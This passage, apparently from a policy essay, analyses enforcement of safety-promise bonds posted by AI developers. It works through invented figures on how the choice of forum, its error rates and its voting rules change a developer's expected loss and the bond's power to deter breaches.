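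The expert could avoid much of the argument over scoring by reporting the result under each side's rule. Once she has the model's replies, scoring them a second way takes little extra work, and the tribunal can choose between the results. The bond would have to cap the number of scoring variants, or the developer could keep asking for more. It should also let the tribunal decide which questions go to the expert, so that the parties can settle disagreements about this without going to court. Reporting both results works less well for safeguards, because the meaning of "adequate" affects what the expert looks for.

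### What the forum does to the developer's expected loss

The choice of forum also affects how much a developer expects to lose by breaking its promise. Take a $200 million bond, which is more likely than $20 million to worry a leading developer. The expected loss is

$$\text{bond}\times\text{chance of a claim}\times\text{chance a true breach is upheld}\times\text{chance of collecting}.$$

Suppose these chances are 60%, 80% and 90%. The expected loss is then $86.4 million, less than half the bond. All the figures here are invented, and each row below changes one of them.

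| What changes | Claim brought | True breach upheld | Money collected | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 80% | 90% | $86.4 million |
| The beneficiary cannot afford an arbitration | 30% | 80% | 90% | $43.2 million |
| The bond pays the beneficiary's costs | 90% | 80% | 90% | $129.6 million |
| The forum misses half of true breaches | 60% | 50% | 90% | $54.0 million |
| The forum misses very few | 60% | 95% | 90% | $102.6 million |
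| The beneficiary must enforce an expert's decision abroad | 60% | 80% | 50% | $48.0 million |
| The money is in escrow | 60% | 80% | 100% | $96.0 million |

If releasing a model early were worth $100 million to the developer, the developer would gain by breaking its promise under the starting figures. Paying the beneficiary's costs would remove that gain, and a more accurate forum would narrowly do so too, but escrow alone would not. The chance of a claim has the most room to improve because it is the lowest of the three probabilities, though with other starting figures a different one could be lowest.

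This seems to favour a cheap forum even if it makes more mistakes. If a quick, cheap procedure raised the chance of a claim to 90% but upheld only 65% of true breaches, the expected loss would be $105.3 million, slightly more than in the accurate forum that hears fewer claims.

But a forum can also take the money from a developer that kept its promise. If the cheap forum gets 35% of those cases wrong too, and its low cost encourages claims against 40% of innocent developers, an innocent developer expects to lose

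$$\$200\ \text{million}\times 0.4\times 0.35\times 0.9=\$25.2\ \text{million}.$$

In the accurate forum, with claims against 10% of innocent developers and an error rate of 5%, an innocent developer expects to lose $0.9 million. Deterrence depends on how much more a developer expects to lose by breaking its promise than by keeping it. That difference is $80.1 million in the cheap forum and $101.7 million in the accurate one, so the accurate forum deters more after all.

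Protecting innocent developers can also reduce the expected loss for guilty ones too much. With the starting chances of a claim and of collecting, a guilty developer would face an expected loss of $96.8 million if forfeiture were decided by a majority vote of three independent specialists, each right 80% of the time. Requiring a unanimous vote for forfeiture would cut this to $55.3 million. If claims were again brought against 10% of innocent developers, the unanimity requirement would save innocent developers less than $2 million each on average.

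A larger bond cannot make up for an inaccurate forum. Doubling the bond to $400 million would double the difference, but would also raise an innocent developer's expected loss in the cheap forum to $50.4 million. A developer free to refuse would probably not sign such a bond, or would sign only if the promise were so easy to keep that nobody could accuse it of a breach.
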